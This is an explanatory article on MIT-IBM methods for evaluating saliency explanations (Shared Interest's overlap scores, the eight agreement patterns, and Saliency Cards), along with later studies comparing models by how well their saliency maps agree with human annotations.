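# Shared Interest and Saliency Cards: two MIT-IBM methods for judging saliency explanations

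## Saliency explanations and why they need judging

A saliency method is a procedure for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes one input, such as a photograph or a product review, and scores each feature of that input (each pixel or word) by how much it mattered to the output. The scores make up a saliency map, which people usually draw as a heatmap over the picture or text. Analysts want these maps because a neural network computes its answers using millions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody can understand just by reading them. They also want them because a model can reach a correct answer for a bad reason. For example, a network might correctly label a skin lesion as cancerous because of an unrelated blip in the clinical photo.

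Researchers at MIT and IBM have proposed two ways of working with these maps more carefully. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover et al., 2022) measures how much a saliency map overlaps with the features people marked as relevant. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh et al., 2022) sets out the properties on which saliency methods differ. A year later, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues turned that scheme into saliency cards, structured documents that each describe one method to help people choose one.

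### What a saliency map shows

MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* gives the example of a photo that an image classifier (a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list) labels as a dog. The saliency map highlights the dog's head, which means that those pixels were important to the model's decision. Human annotators, who mark up such photos for research datasets, would draw a box around the whole dog, so the map and the box overlap only partly.

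Six saliency methods recur in this work, and they calculate importance in quite different ways. Vanilla gradients takes the derivative of the model's score for a label with respect to each pixel, so a pixel is important if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, a common design for image models, and takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map of regions. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline input, often an all-black image, moves in small steps towards the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, fits a simple model to the results and uses the simple model's coefficients as scores. SHAP uses game theory, treating the features as players and the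 model's output as a payout to divide among them. Sufficient input subsets, or SIS, removes features to find a small set that is enough for the model to make its prediction above some confidence threshold.

These recipes can give different maps for the same model and the same input without anyone having made a mistake. A toy model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the output be $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, and let the input be $x = 2$. Changing $x$ a little changes nothing, so vanilla gradients gives the feature a score of 0. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives

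$$(2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. That is the entire output. The 0 is a true description of what a small edit would do at this point, and the 1 is a true description of how the output rose from nothing to its present value. Somebody who looks at two heatmaps, and has no idea which quantity each one displays, will probably conclude that one of them is broken.

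### Faithfulness, agreement and fit

People often confuse three questions about a saliency map. The first is whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. The second is whether it agrees with human judgement about which features matter. The third is whether the method behind it suits the user's task.

Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no independent record of the model's "reasons" to compare the map with. Researchers therefore use proxy tests, several of which Boggust and colleagues review in *Beyond Faithfulness*. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) scramble the model's weights and check whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the model learned. Kindermans and colleagues (2019) shift the inputs by a constant and check whether the map stays the same. Samek and colleagues (2017) gradually replace the highest-scoring features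 with noise and measure how much the output changes. Other researchers have proposed axioms. One, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the neutral one. In the toy model above, integrated gradients satisfies this axiom but vanilla gradients does not. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) found that the tests can rank the same methods inconsistently, so calling a method "faithful" without naming the test is not very informative.

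A classifier can label an image correctly even when its saliency map doesn't match the region a person marked as relevant. In one example from the *Shared Interest* paper, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, correctly labels a photo "snowmobile". The saliency map, produced by LIME, highlights the rider's helmet, while the human annotation covers the snowmobile.

If the map is faithful, the classifier has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but would fail elsewhere. Snowmobile helmets tend to appear in photos with snowmobiles, so the helmet is a decent clue within the dataset but a poor one for a snowmobile parked outside a shed with nobody on it. The analyst needed to see that the map differs from the annotation. If another saliency method had highlighted the snowmobile while the classifier still relied on the helmet,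 its map would have matched the annotation and hidden the fault.

That second case is plausible. Earlier studies that Boggust, Suresh and colleagues cite found that some saliency methods are prone to recovering the input image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient approach, does not reliably reflect changes in the model's parameters. A map that mostly traces the prominent object in a photo will often land inside an annotator's box, whether or not the model used that object.

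A mismatch with the annotation has at least two possible causes: the model relied on something that people would not have picked, or the map misrepresents the model. A match is ambiguous in the same way. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues call the fidelity of saliency methods "an orthogonal issue" because even a perfectly accurate method would still explain only one instance at a time. That seems a fair reason to work on a separate problem, but the scores still depend on faithfulness. They acknowledge among their limitations that if the saliency method gives a wrong account of the model, the measured agreement will be wrong too.

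The opposite confusion can arise when someone grades a saliency method by how well its maps match human annotations. In the 2023 *Saliency Cards* paper, Boggust and colleagues limit this grading to tests where the model is known to rely on the annotated features. In other settings, a method that correctly highlighted the helmet would score lower for doing so.

(One photo does not establish that the classifier depends on helmets, in any case. The authors suggest looking at more images of snowmobiles and snowmobile helmets. The telling ones would presumably be those that contain one without the other.)

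Faithfulness and agreement don't determine whether a method fits the task. Someone comparing a convolutional network with a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, can't use Grad-CAM for both, because a random forest has no convolutional layer. LIME works on both. In the toy model, the 0 is the right answer for finding the effect of a small edit, and the 1 is right for accounting for the whole output.

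*Beyond Faithfulness* argues that faithfulness is not a productive goal for saliency methods. A printout of a model's weights would reflect its behaviour completely and accurately, but would be useless to nearly everybody. A saliency map is readable because it leaves out most of that information, much as test accuracy compresses a model's performance into one number. On this view, people should treat saliency methods as abstractions that keep some information and sacrifice the rest, and choose among them by what they keep.

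This works well against the demand that a map be complete, but it is less convincing against the demand that a map be accurate, because a map can leave out nearly everything and still be wrong about what it includes. If a heatmap highlights the snowmobile when the classifier used the helmet, the error doesn't make the map simpler. In practice, Saliency Cards keeps most of what the critic would want. It breaks faithfulness into narrower properties, such as whether the map responds to changes in the model and in the input, and users can look up test results for the properties that matter to their job.

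### Two practical problems

*Shared Interest* addresses a problem of scale. Saliency methods explain one instance at a time, usually as a single heatmap that an analyst interprets by eye, influenced by what they already believe about the model. Training sets commonly contain millions of inputs, so inspecting every heatmap is often infeasible. If the analyst inspects only some examples, the conclusions depend on which ones they chose. Twenty sensible heatmaps could mean that the model is sound, or that the sample missed the helmet cases.

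Even people who build saliency methods work like this. A developer of SIS told Boggust and colleagues that the SIS team had "skimmed through a big file" of unsorted reviews in its original analysis. They noticed patterns but found it hard to keep track of the different cases. Shared Interest addresses this by scoring the overlap between map and annotation for every input, so that an analyst can sort and filter the whole dataset.

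Saliency cards address an earlier step, the choice of method. For the 2023 paper, Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including machine-learning researchers, developers of saliency methods, a consultant and a computational biologist. Eight had used saliency methods, most commonly LIME, which five had used. All eight had chosen their methods by popularity in earlier work, and two also mentioned ease of implementation. They rarely considered how the algorithms differed or whether a method suited their task, and they were often unsure afterwards whether they had chosen well. Some worried that another method would have given more accurate results.

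It would be a stretch to generalise from eight people, particularly as four of the nine interviewees came from the authors' professional network and the rest from an open call on Twitter and in the authors' organisations. But any bias probably makes the finding stronger. The interviewees had more expertise than the typical user, and four of them develop or evaluate saliency methods, yet they still chose by popularity. They wanted a more principled way to choose, but the amount of reading stopped them. One of the developers complained that "new methods come out every day" and that getting through all the papers takes a lot of time. A saliency card gathers that scattered information into a summary of one method under ten attributes.

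### The papers and the people behind them

Shared Interest began when Angie Boggust, an MIT graduate student, was a summer intern under Hendrik Strobelt at IBM Research. According to MIT News, Boggust then expanded the project at MIT with adviser Arvind Satyanarayan, who heads the university's Visualization Group, while Strobelt and his IBM colleague Benjamin Hoover helped deploy the case studies. The four wrote the 2022 paper together.

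*Shared Interest* began in 2020 as a demonstration at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the subtitle "Human Annotations vs. AI Saliency". It offered metrics for ranking images by how well the explanation matched the object's location, and applied them to a widely used image classifier and a model for predicting melanoma. A 2021 workshop version at ICML, another machine-learning conference, changed the subtitle, added eight recurring patterns of model behaviour and reported work with representative users. The full paper came out at CHI 2022, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. This choice of venue suggests that the researchers saw their contribution more as helping people to read saliency maps than as computing better ones.

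*Beyond Faithfulness* appeared in June 2022 and described nine dimensions of saliency methods. Boggust and Harini Suresh, also at MIT, were joint first authors, and Strobelt, John Guttag of MIT and Satyanarayan were coauthors. The paper presented saliency cards as one application of the framework among others. In 2023 the same five authors published *Saliency Cards*, now named after the cards, at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It replaced the nine dimensions with ten attributes. One of the ten, label sensitivity, was not a separate dimension in the earlier paper. It concerns whether a map changes when the user requests an explanation for a different label.

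According to the MIT Visualization Group's website, Boggust defended a doctoral thesis in May 2026 and has since taken a research post at Apple, and Suresh is now on the faculty at Brown University.

Both papers were supported by a grant from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and sponsored by the United States Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator. The saliency cards work also had an award from the National Science Foundation, and a Kerr Fellowship supported Suresh. IBM and MIT announced the Watson AI Lab in September 2017, with IBM promising $240 million over ten years, according to Campus Technology's *MIT and IBM Partner to Establish $240 Million AI Research Lab* (2017). In April 2026 they turned it into the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which covers quantum computing and algorithms as well as AI. By then the Watson AI Lab had funded more than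 210 research projects, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*.

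## How to score a model's saliency against human annotations

Shared Interest compares two sets of features for every input in a dataset. The annotation set, $G$, contains the features that people marked as relevant. The saliency set, $S$, contains the features that a saliency method identifies as important to the model. The analyst obtains $G$, runs the saliency method, applies a threshold to its scores to get $S$, calculates three measures of overlap, and uses them to sort and group the inputs. The measures are simple to calculate, but they depend heavily on the choice of annotations, saliency method and threshold.

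### Getting the two sets

$G$ usually comes from existing annotations. *Shared Interest* uses boxes around objects in ImageNet photos, outlines of skin lesions, and sentences in beer reviews that discuss one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma. Only some ImageNet photos have boxes, so the ImageNet examples cover only the dog and vehicle photos that have them.

These annotations mark where the object is, which isn't quite the same as what a person would use to recognise it. People can recognise a dog from its face alone, but might need to see an ice rink to know that a black disc is a hockey puck. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) instead scored Grad-CAM and LIME maps against a baseline of human attention, using a measure that needs no threshold, and found this more effective than using object outlines.

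To get $S$, the analyst has to decide which features count as important. SIS makes this easy because it returns a set of features, whereas most other methods return a continuous score for each one. In the ImageNet examples, LIME scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and $S$ consists of the five patches that pushed the model most strongly towards its prediction. Shared Interest saves the analyst time but doesn't reduce the computation. LIME runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of each image, so scoring a million photos would take a billion runs.

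### Three scores

With both sets in hand, the analyst calculates intersection over union (IoU), ground truth coverage (GTC) and saliency coverage (SC). "Ground truth" is the paper's term for the human annotation. Vertical bars stand for the number of features in a set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

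IoU, GTC and SC all range from 0 to 1, and each is equivalent to an older measure. IoU is the Jaccard index, a standard measure of how similar two sets are. GTC corresponds to recall, the share of the annotated features that the saliency set recovers. SC corresponds to precision, the share of the saliency set that lies within the annotation.

IoU reaches 1 only when the two sets are identical. Neither GTC nor SC means much alone, because each can reach 1 when the sets are very different. A saliency set that covers the whole photo has a GTC of 1, and a saliency set of one pixel on the dog's ear has an SC of 1.

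Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the annotator's box covers 40 of them. With a strict threshold, the saliency set has 20 pixels, 16 of them in the box. With a looser threshold, it has 50 pixels, 32 of them in the box.

| Threshold | Pixels in $S$ | Pixels in both sets | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 16 | 16/44 = 0.36 | 16/40 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Loose | 50 | 32 | 32/58 = 0.55 | 32/40 = 0.80 | 32/50 = 0.64 |

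Both rows use the same model, image and saliency map, and only the threshold differs. If scores above 0.5 count as high, the strict threshold gives a high SC and a low GTC, which makes it look as if the model relied on only part of the object. The loose threshold makes all three scores high, so the model seems to have used the object much as a person would.

The three scores contain only two independent quantities. The union of two sets has $|G| + |S| - |G \cap S|$ members, and dividing this by $|G \cap S|$ gives

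$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\text{SC}} - 1,$$

provided that the sets overlap at all. For the strict threshold, $2.5 + 1.25 - 1 = 2.75$, and $1/2.75$ is 0.36. IoU is therefore a summary of the other two, and it can't be higher than either of them. It also hides the direction of a mismatch. A saliency set of 80 pixels that includes 32 of the 40 in the box has an IoU of 0.36 too, but its GTC is 0.80 and its SC is 0.40. That map covers most of the object plus a great deal of background, while the strict map covers a small part of the object and little else.

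It also helps to compare these scores with those of a random map. If $S$ were chosen at random from the image's $N$ pixels, its expected SC would be $|G|/N$, which is 0.40 here, and its expected GTC would be $|S|/N$. The strict map's SC of 0.80 is twice the chance level, while the loose map's 0.64 is only 1.6 times. GTC gives the same two ratios, since its chance level rises from 0.20 to 0.50 as the saliency set grows. So the looser threshold raised the IoU but lowered both scores relative to chance. In a close-up where the box fills 90% of the photo, random pixels would average an SC of 0.90. The formulas don't correct for chance overlap, so a high SC is weaker evidence when the object is large.

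### Eight patterns of agreement and error

Once every input has its scores, sorting the correctly classified photos by IoU, lowest first, puts cases like the snowmobile helmet at the top. Boggust and colleagues built demos that let users filter by score, label and prediction, and that draw the annotation in yellow and the saliency set in orange.

The demos can also filter examples by eight patterns, which are defined by the scores and whether the prediction was correct. The researchers developed these patterns by sorting and inspecting examples, then refined the definitions as they tried more datasets and models.

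| Scores | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |

For the beer reviews, the model predicts a rating between 0 and 1 instead of a label, so a prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating.

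The human-aligned example is a photo of a trailer truck in which the saliency set covers almost the entire box. In the matching confuser, the saliency set covers the vehicle just as well, but the photo is labeled "moped" and the model predicts "motor scooter", which is an understandable error. Shared Interest recommends checking confusers for imprecise labels.

In one example of the sufficient subset, the annotation box surrounds a whole tractor, but LIME highlights the tyre. A beer review shows the same pattern, with a saliency set that contains 4 of the 29 annotated words: "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla". The scores don't distinguish these two cases, though they call for different responses. Many of the review's annotated words are filler that a reader would ignore, but a classifier that identifies tractors by their tyres may fail on other vehicles.

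The insufficient-subset example shows how much a photo's category can depend on the form of the annotation. In the photo, two whippets are sitting in a shopping cart. The label is "shopping cart", the model predicts "whippet", and the saliency set covers the dogs' faces. The faces lie inside the box around the cart, so they count as part of the cart. A tight outline of the cart's frame would exclude them, and the photo would be classed as a distractor instead.

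In the paper's example of a "distractor", a moped stands in front of a church. The model predicts "church", and LIME highlights the dome. Some mismatch is expected when a prediction is wrong, because the annotation marks the labeled object while the saliency map explains the predicted label. Here the model found a real church, but ImageNet allows only one label per photo, which is a known flaw. Low overlap is more worrying in a beer review where the model predicts the aroma rating correctly using the word "zilch", which the reviewer wrote about the taste. This case belongs to the "sufficient context" category, and it suggests that the model uses opinions about one aspect to guess the rating of another.

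When GTC is high and SC is low, the saliency set covers the object and a large area around it. If the model's prediction is correct, the case is called context dependent. For example, the saliency set covers a streetcar and its tracks, and the model predicts "streetcar". If the prediction is wrong, the case is called context confusion, as when the saliency set covers a trailer truck and the field beside it, and the model predicts "harvester".

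The eight categories overlap as the paper words them, although MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) says the technique sorts each decision into "one of eight categories". Since IoU can't exceed GTC or SC, an input with a low value for either also has a low IoU. With a single cut-off at 0.5, the strict version of the 100-pixel image would count as a sufficient subset and also, if the prediction was correct, as sufficient context, even though 16 of its 20 salient pixels are in the box. Context-dependent inputs have the same problem.

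Using separate cut-offs for each pattern reduces the overlap. Boggust and colleagues don't give any in the paper's text or in the instructions for their Python package, but screenshots of two demos show the filters in use. In the skin-lesion demo, they select sufficient context with an IoU between 0.0 and 0.1, and all ten lesions on the screen score 0.0 on every measure. In the beer-review demo, they select sufficient subset with an SC between 0.7 and 1.0 and a GTC between 0.0 and 0.3.

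A saliency set of three pixels, all inside the 40-pixel box, would match both filters, with an SC of 1 and an IoU and GTC of 0.075. The strict version of the worked example would match neither, because its GTC of 0.40 is too high for one filter and its IoU of 0.36 is too high for the other. The eight patterns therefore work better for searching a dataset than for dividing it into groups to count. An analyst who wants counts could reserve the low-IoU patterns for inputs where both GTC and SC are low, and add a group for inputs that match no pattern.

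### Choosing a threshold

In an appendix, Boggust and colleagues compare nine score cut-offs across seven saliency methods. On photos of vehicles, stricter cut-offs lowered IoU and GTC and raised SC, as in the 100-pixel example. Only the direction of GTC is certain for every image, because it can't rise when the saliency set loses pixels. IoU will rise if $S$ starts out much larger than $G$, because a stricter cut-off will then mostly remove background.

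One option is to keep every feature whose score exceeds the map's mean by some margin. Shared Interest uses a margin of one standard deviation for vanilla gradients. The size of $S$ can then vary from image to image, because a map with a few sharp peaks yields a small set and a more even map can yield a larger one. This method assumes that the size of the differences between scores is meaningful, not just their order.

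Another option is to keep a fixed share of the features, such as the top 5%. This assumes that roughly the same amount of every input matters. In a 100-pixel image, the saliency set would always have five pixels. GTC could then reach 1 if the annotation covers five pixels, but couldn't exceed 0.125 if it covers 40, however well the map matches the object. The cut-off alone therefore tends to make large objects look like subset cases. Shared Interest describes fixed shares as acceptable when annotations are of similar size across the dataset, as in normalised medical images. When sizes vary a lot, it favours a cut-off based on the scores' values or the model's behaviour.

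The analyst can also give $S$ the same number of features as $G$. This removes the size problem, but it makes GTC and SC equal because they now have the same denominator. Neither score can be high while the other is low, so four of the eight patterns disappear, and the three scores reduce to a single quantity.

A threshold can also be based on the model's behaviour. For integrated gradients on the beer reviews, the procedure adds words from the highest score down until the model can make its original prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence. This assumes that the model still makes sensible predictions when most of a review's words are missing. Because the procedure stops as soon as the model reaches that confidence, a review that praises the aroma three times might have only one of those phrases in its saliency set. Its GTC would then be low even if the model also uses the other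 two.

*Shared Interest* describes its method as "robust to discretization procedure" (discretization here means thresholding) in the main text, but says in the appendix that the scores depend on the technique. Both can be true if "robust" means that the method finds interesting cases under many different thresholds. An individual image's score can still change with the threshold, as the 100-pixel example shows.

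Shared Interest says that people should compare scores only within one saliency method and one thresholding technique. Grad-CAM tends to produce solid regions, while vanilla gradients often produ

s scattered pixels, and solid regions often score higher against a box. If one model averaged an IoU of 0.5 with Grad-CAM and another averaged 0.3 with vanilla gradients, the difference would not show that the first model agrees with people more, or that Grad-CAM is the better method.

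The cut-offs for "high" and "low" also depend on these choices, and Shared Interest recommends setting them by looking at the distribution of scores. That makes sense for finding unusual inputs, but it is a problem for reporting what share of a model's decisions are "human aligned". If "high" means the top quarter of the IoU scores, a quarter of the inputs will have a high IoU even if the model is terrible. To compare two models, an analyst would have to fix the cut-offs in advance and apply the same ones to both.

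### Painting a region instead

People rarely have annotations for real-world data because collecting them is slow and laborious. For a single image, though, the user can supply one. Boggust and colleagues built a demo in which the user paints part of a photo to define $G$. The demo uses vanilla gradients to produce a saliency map for each of the classifier's 1,000 labels. For each map, it ignores the sign of the gradients and keeps the pixels more than one standard deviation above the mean as the saliency set. It then scores each set against $G$ and returns the labels with the highest overlap.

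Shared Interest tries this on a photo of a man and an otterhound sitting on a bench in front of a rock wall. It takes six painted regions in turn and ranks the labels by IoU.

| Painted region | Top three labels |
|---|---|
| Dog's head and body | Leonberg, Great Pyrenees, malamute |
| Dog's head | Saluki, Afghan hound, basset |
| Dog's nose | Saluki, Old English sheepdog, Sealyham terrier |
| Man's hat | Sombrero, cowboy hat, bonnet |
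| Man's hand | Cleaver, notebook, space bar |
| Rock wall | Cliff, cliff dwelling, promontory |

None of the dog regions returns "otterhound", the photo's label. But with 1,000 possible labels, getting nine dog breeds out of nine, three hats and three kinds of rocky place would be very unlikely by chance. The Shared Interest paper suggests that the classifier has learned features that dogs have in common, as well as information about backgrounds, even though its training labels describe foreground objects.

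This is good evidence that the classifier connects those parts of the photo with related labels, but not that it would predict "sombrero" for this photo. Vanilla gradients measures sensitivity to small changes, so it produces a map for "sombrero" even if that label's score is tiny. The demo also returns the best matches even when they are all poor. When the painted region is as small as a nose, IoU may be low for every label, because a saliency set much larger than the region scores poorly even if it covers the whole region.

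The hand is the most interesting case because the classifier has no label for hands. It returns objects that people often hold or touch, so it might rely on hands to recognise them. Shared Interest says that this needs further analysis. One way to test this would be to run the classifier on photos of cleavers with no hand in them.

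## What agreement scores have revealed and where they mislead

Boggust and colleagues tried Shared Interest with two experts, a dermatologist judging a medical model and a researcher who helped develop SIS. Both found faults by looking at individual examples. Later studies averaged the scores over whole datasets to compare models, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Two experts look for faults

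The dermatologist had to decide whether to trust a melanoma classifier. The researchers had trained it on a public set of lesion photos, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malignant lesions and on benign ones) was 0.822. The saliency sets came from LIME, and the annotations were outlines of the lesions. For 30 minutes, the researchers showed examples from the eight patterns and asked open-ended questions, while the dermatologist suggested what to look at next.

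At first the dermatologist liked the model, saying of malignant lesions where the saliency set matched the outline that "obviously it does a pretty good job". They were intrigued when saliency extended onto the surrounding skin, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented border and the model might be detecting changes that doctors miss. In the low-overlap images, however, the model seemed to rely on distant skin or on artefacts in the photo. The artefacts appeared only in benign images in this dataset, so they were a shortcut that could fail in a clinic. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" because there were too many such cases, although they could have tolerated a few.

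That seems a sensible reaction, but the filter groups the bad cases on one screen, which can make them look more common than they are. The paper doesn't report how many bad cases there were, or what happened to the predictions when someone removed the artefacts.

The SIS researcher spent 45 minutes re-examining explanations of beer reviews, this time for the beer's appearance. Most reviews had a high SC, which matched the SIS team's original analysis. But the sufficient-subset filter also showed correct predictions that rested on the single word "beautiful", general praise that shouldn't be enough to distinguish appearance from taste or aroma. Among the correct predictions with low overlap, the researcher found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations, which they had not noticed in the original analysis.

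These sessions had one participant each and no comparison condition. They show that an expert using Shared Interest can find annotation errors that an earlier reading missed, but not that the method works better than spending 30 minutes with a random sample or sorting by the model's confidence. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a dermatologist looking at random images might have missed the model's reliance on background, which is plausible but untested. The SIS researcher could at least compare the session with their own earlier work, but a second look at familiar data often turns up something new with any tool. Nobody checked whether discarding the melanoma model was right, for instance by testing it on photos from another hospital.

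### Averaging the scores over a dataset

*Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) turns the scores into a measure of a whole model by averaging IoU and the Pointing Game separately over a dataset. The Pointing Game is an older measure that considers only the most salient pixel, so it needs no threshold. An image scores 1 if that pixel lies inside the annotation and 0 if it doesn't.

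They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding a small coloured square to the corner of every image. One model trained on images where the square's colour was random, and the other on images where each digit had its own square colour, so the second model could identify digits by colour alone. The annotation was the digit's white pixels, and the saliency maps came from vanilla gradients.

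| Training images | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Mean IoU with digit | Top pixel on digit | Top pixel on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 0.294 | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 0.087 | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The agreement scores clearly distinguish the two models. Both are over 98% accurate on the images with matching colours, so a developer who had only those images might well choose the worse model.

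However, the sound model's mean IoU is only 0.294, and its most salient pixel misses the digit in 30% of images, although it never falls on the square. One likely reason is that the annotation leaves out blank pixels, which help distinguish a 3 from an 8. Someone who saw 0.294 without the other model's 0.087 might have thought that something was wrong.

The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and models that predict whether a person is smiling. Bang and colleagues built a training set in which almost all black-haired people were smiling and almost all blond people were not. The resulting model was 93.6% accurate on a similarly biased test set, but 15% and 47% accurate on the two groups that broke the pattern. The most salient pixel in its Grad-CAM maps was never on the mouth, while for a model trained on balanced data it was there 26.3% of the time.

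Bang and colleagues are partly right to present this as a way to find bias without guessing its source in advance. The developer doesn't have to suspect hair, but does have to decide that a smile is in the mouth. Their next experiment shows how much that decision matters. They trained three models on the balanced data, all with 92% to 93% accuracy, and compared the maps with several parts of the face. The top pixel was on the mouth 84% of the time for model A, 39% for model C and 0.2% for model B, which mostly used the nose area. Judged by the mouth alone, model B looks about as bad as the hair-biased model. Only the scores for the other regions showed that its top pixel was almost never on the hair.

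Finally, they scored 195 ImageNet classifiers. IoU and the Pointing Game ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with vanilla gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so the choice of saliency method could matter more than the choice of model. Some accurate models had low agreement, and some inaccurate ones had high agreement. Agreement also failed to predict how well a model adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, when given one example per category. This test therefore gave no evidence that models with higher agreement generalise better.

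### A ranking that changes with the saliency method

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, used the Shared Interest scores to ask which kinds of image classifier agree most with people. They took 100 ImageNet photos, with masks that combined many people's judgements of what mattered, and ran four models with two saliency methods. Two of the models were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers, a design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The saliency methods were Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions. These are the mean IoU scores:

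| Model | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

Swin-T ranks first under Grad-CAM and last under XRAI. The model, photos and human masks are the same in both columns, so the way Swin-T classifies images can't explain the reversal. Some gaps are too small to be meaningful, including Swin-T's lead over ResNet-101 under Grad-CAM and its deficit to CaiT under XRAI, but the drop in its score from 0.264 under Grad-CAM to 0.079 under XRAI is large.

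According to the paper's abstract, convolutional networks agree with people more than transformers do under XRAI, and less under Grad-CAM. The table supports only the XRAI claim. Under Grad-CAM, CaiT's low score brings the average for the two transformers down to 0.18, below the 0.20 average for the two convolutional networks.

Comparing models within a single column follows Shared Interest's rule against comparing scores across saliency methods, but different columns still rank the models differently. Such a comparison can therefore show at most that one model agrees with people more than another under a particular saliency method, such as Grad-CAM. Bang and colleagues later noticed that vanilla gradients often highlights rectangular patches in transformers, and they cautioned that scores aren't directly comparable between architectures even when the saliency method is the same.

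Morrison and colleagues call their work preliminary, and by 2026 the four classifiers are old enough that their ranking hardly matters, but the measurement problem would be the same with newer models.

### Four causes of a low score

A low score can come from the model, the saliency method, the annotation or the threshold. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, mentions the first two when it discusses explanations that look unreasonable. The beer reviews and the smile models show that the annotation can also lower a score, and the 100-pixel example in the previous section shows the same for the threshold.

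| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A strict cut-off keeps only a small part of a large object | Recalculate at several cut-offs, or use the Pointing Game |
| Annotation | The mouth alone stands for a smile | Read the low-scoring examples and try other regions |
| Saliency method | Swin-T under XRAI | Run another method on the same model, and test both on a model with a planted cue |
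| Model | The coloured square replaces the digit | Change the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes |

It makes sense to work down the table because the early checks take little effort. Only the last one tests the model directly. For the snowmobile photo, that would mean painting out the helmet and running the classifier again. But a photo with a smudge in place of a head is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction might change for that reason alone. Replacing the cue with an ordinary alternative is a cleaner test, as in the MNIST experiment, where giving the squares random colours reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 46.1%.

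These checks are still needed when results are averaged over many decisions. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods can be inconsistent or misleading, and correctly note that averaging accounts for one-off mistakes. But an error that recurs in every image, like the rectangular patches, remains in the average.

### Can agreement grade a saliency method?

Grading saliency methods by agreement would penalise one that correctly highlighted the snowmobile helmet. The same problem arises with the MNIST model that reads colours. A method that merely traced the digit would score higher than a faithful one, and a developer who chose it would never find out about the square. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that the problem arises because the human reference is independent of the model.

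Researchers usually call this plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods found that plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

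The same paper argues against the criterion even for reasonably faithful methods. Every model makes some wrong predictions, and a convincing explanation will persuade users to accept them. Shared Interest calls these cases confusers, where the saliency set matches the annotation but the answer is wrong. The paper argues instead for explanations that are more plausible when the model's decision is better, so that users can tell when to distrust the model.

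This objection has less force against the main use of Shared Interest, which is to find faults in a model, because there the analyst is looking for faithful maps that score badly. The objection partly applies to the SIS session. The researcher took the high SC scores as a sign that SIS was capturing meaningful information, reasoning that a good model learns the right features and so the explanations should lie among them. The predictions based on "beautiful" gave some reason to doubt that the model had learned the right features.

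The coloured square meets the condition that *Saliency Cards* sets for such grading, because researchers know that the model relies on it. The model's accuracy collapses without the matching colours. Vanilla gradients put their top pixel in the square 93.7% of the time, which counts in that method's favour. Boggust and colleagues also propose repeating existing tests of faithfulness, such as scrambling a model's weights, and recording how much IoU, GTC and SC change. The objection mostly doesn't apply to this proposal, because it measures how the scores respond to changes in the model and gives no credit for a high score alone.

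Some researchers also defend agreement as a measure of how understandable an explanation is. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, accept that agreement doesn't imply correctness, since an explanation should faithfully highlight a spurious correlation if the model relies on one. But they argue that people find explanations easier to understand when these match their expectations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and makes plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility among the goals for explanations.

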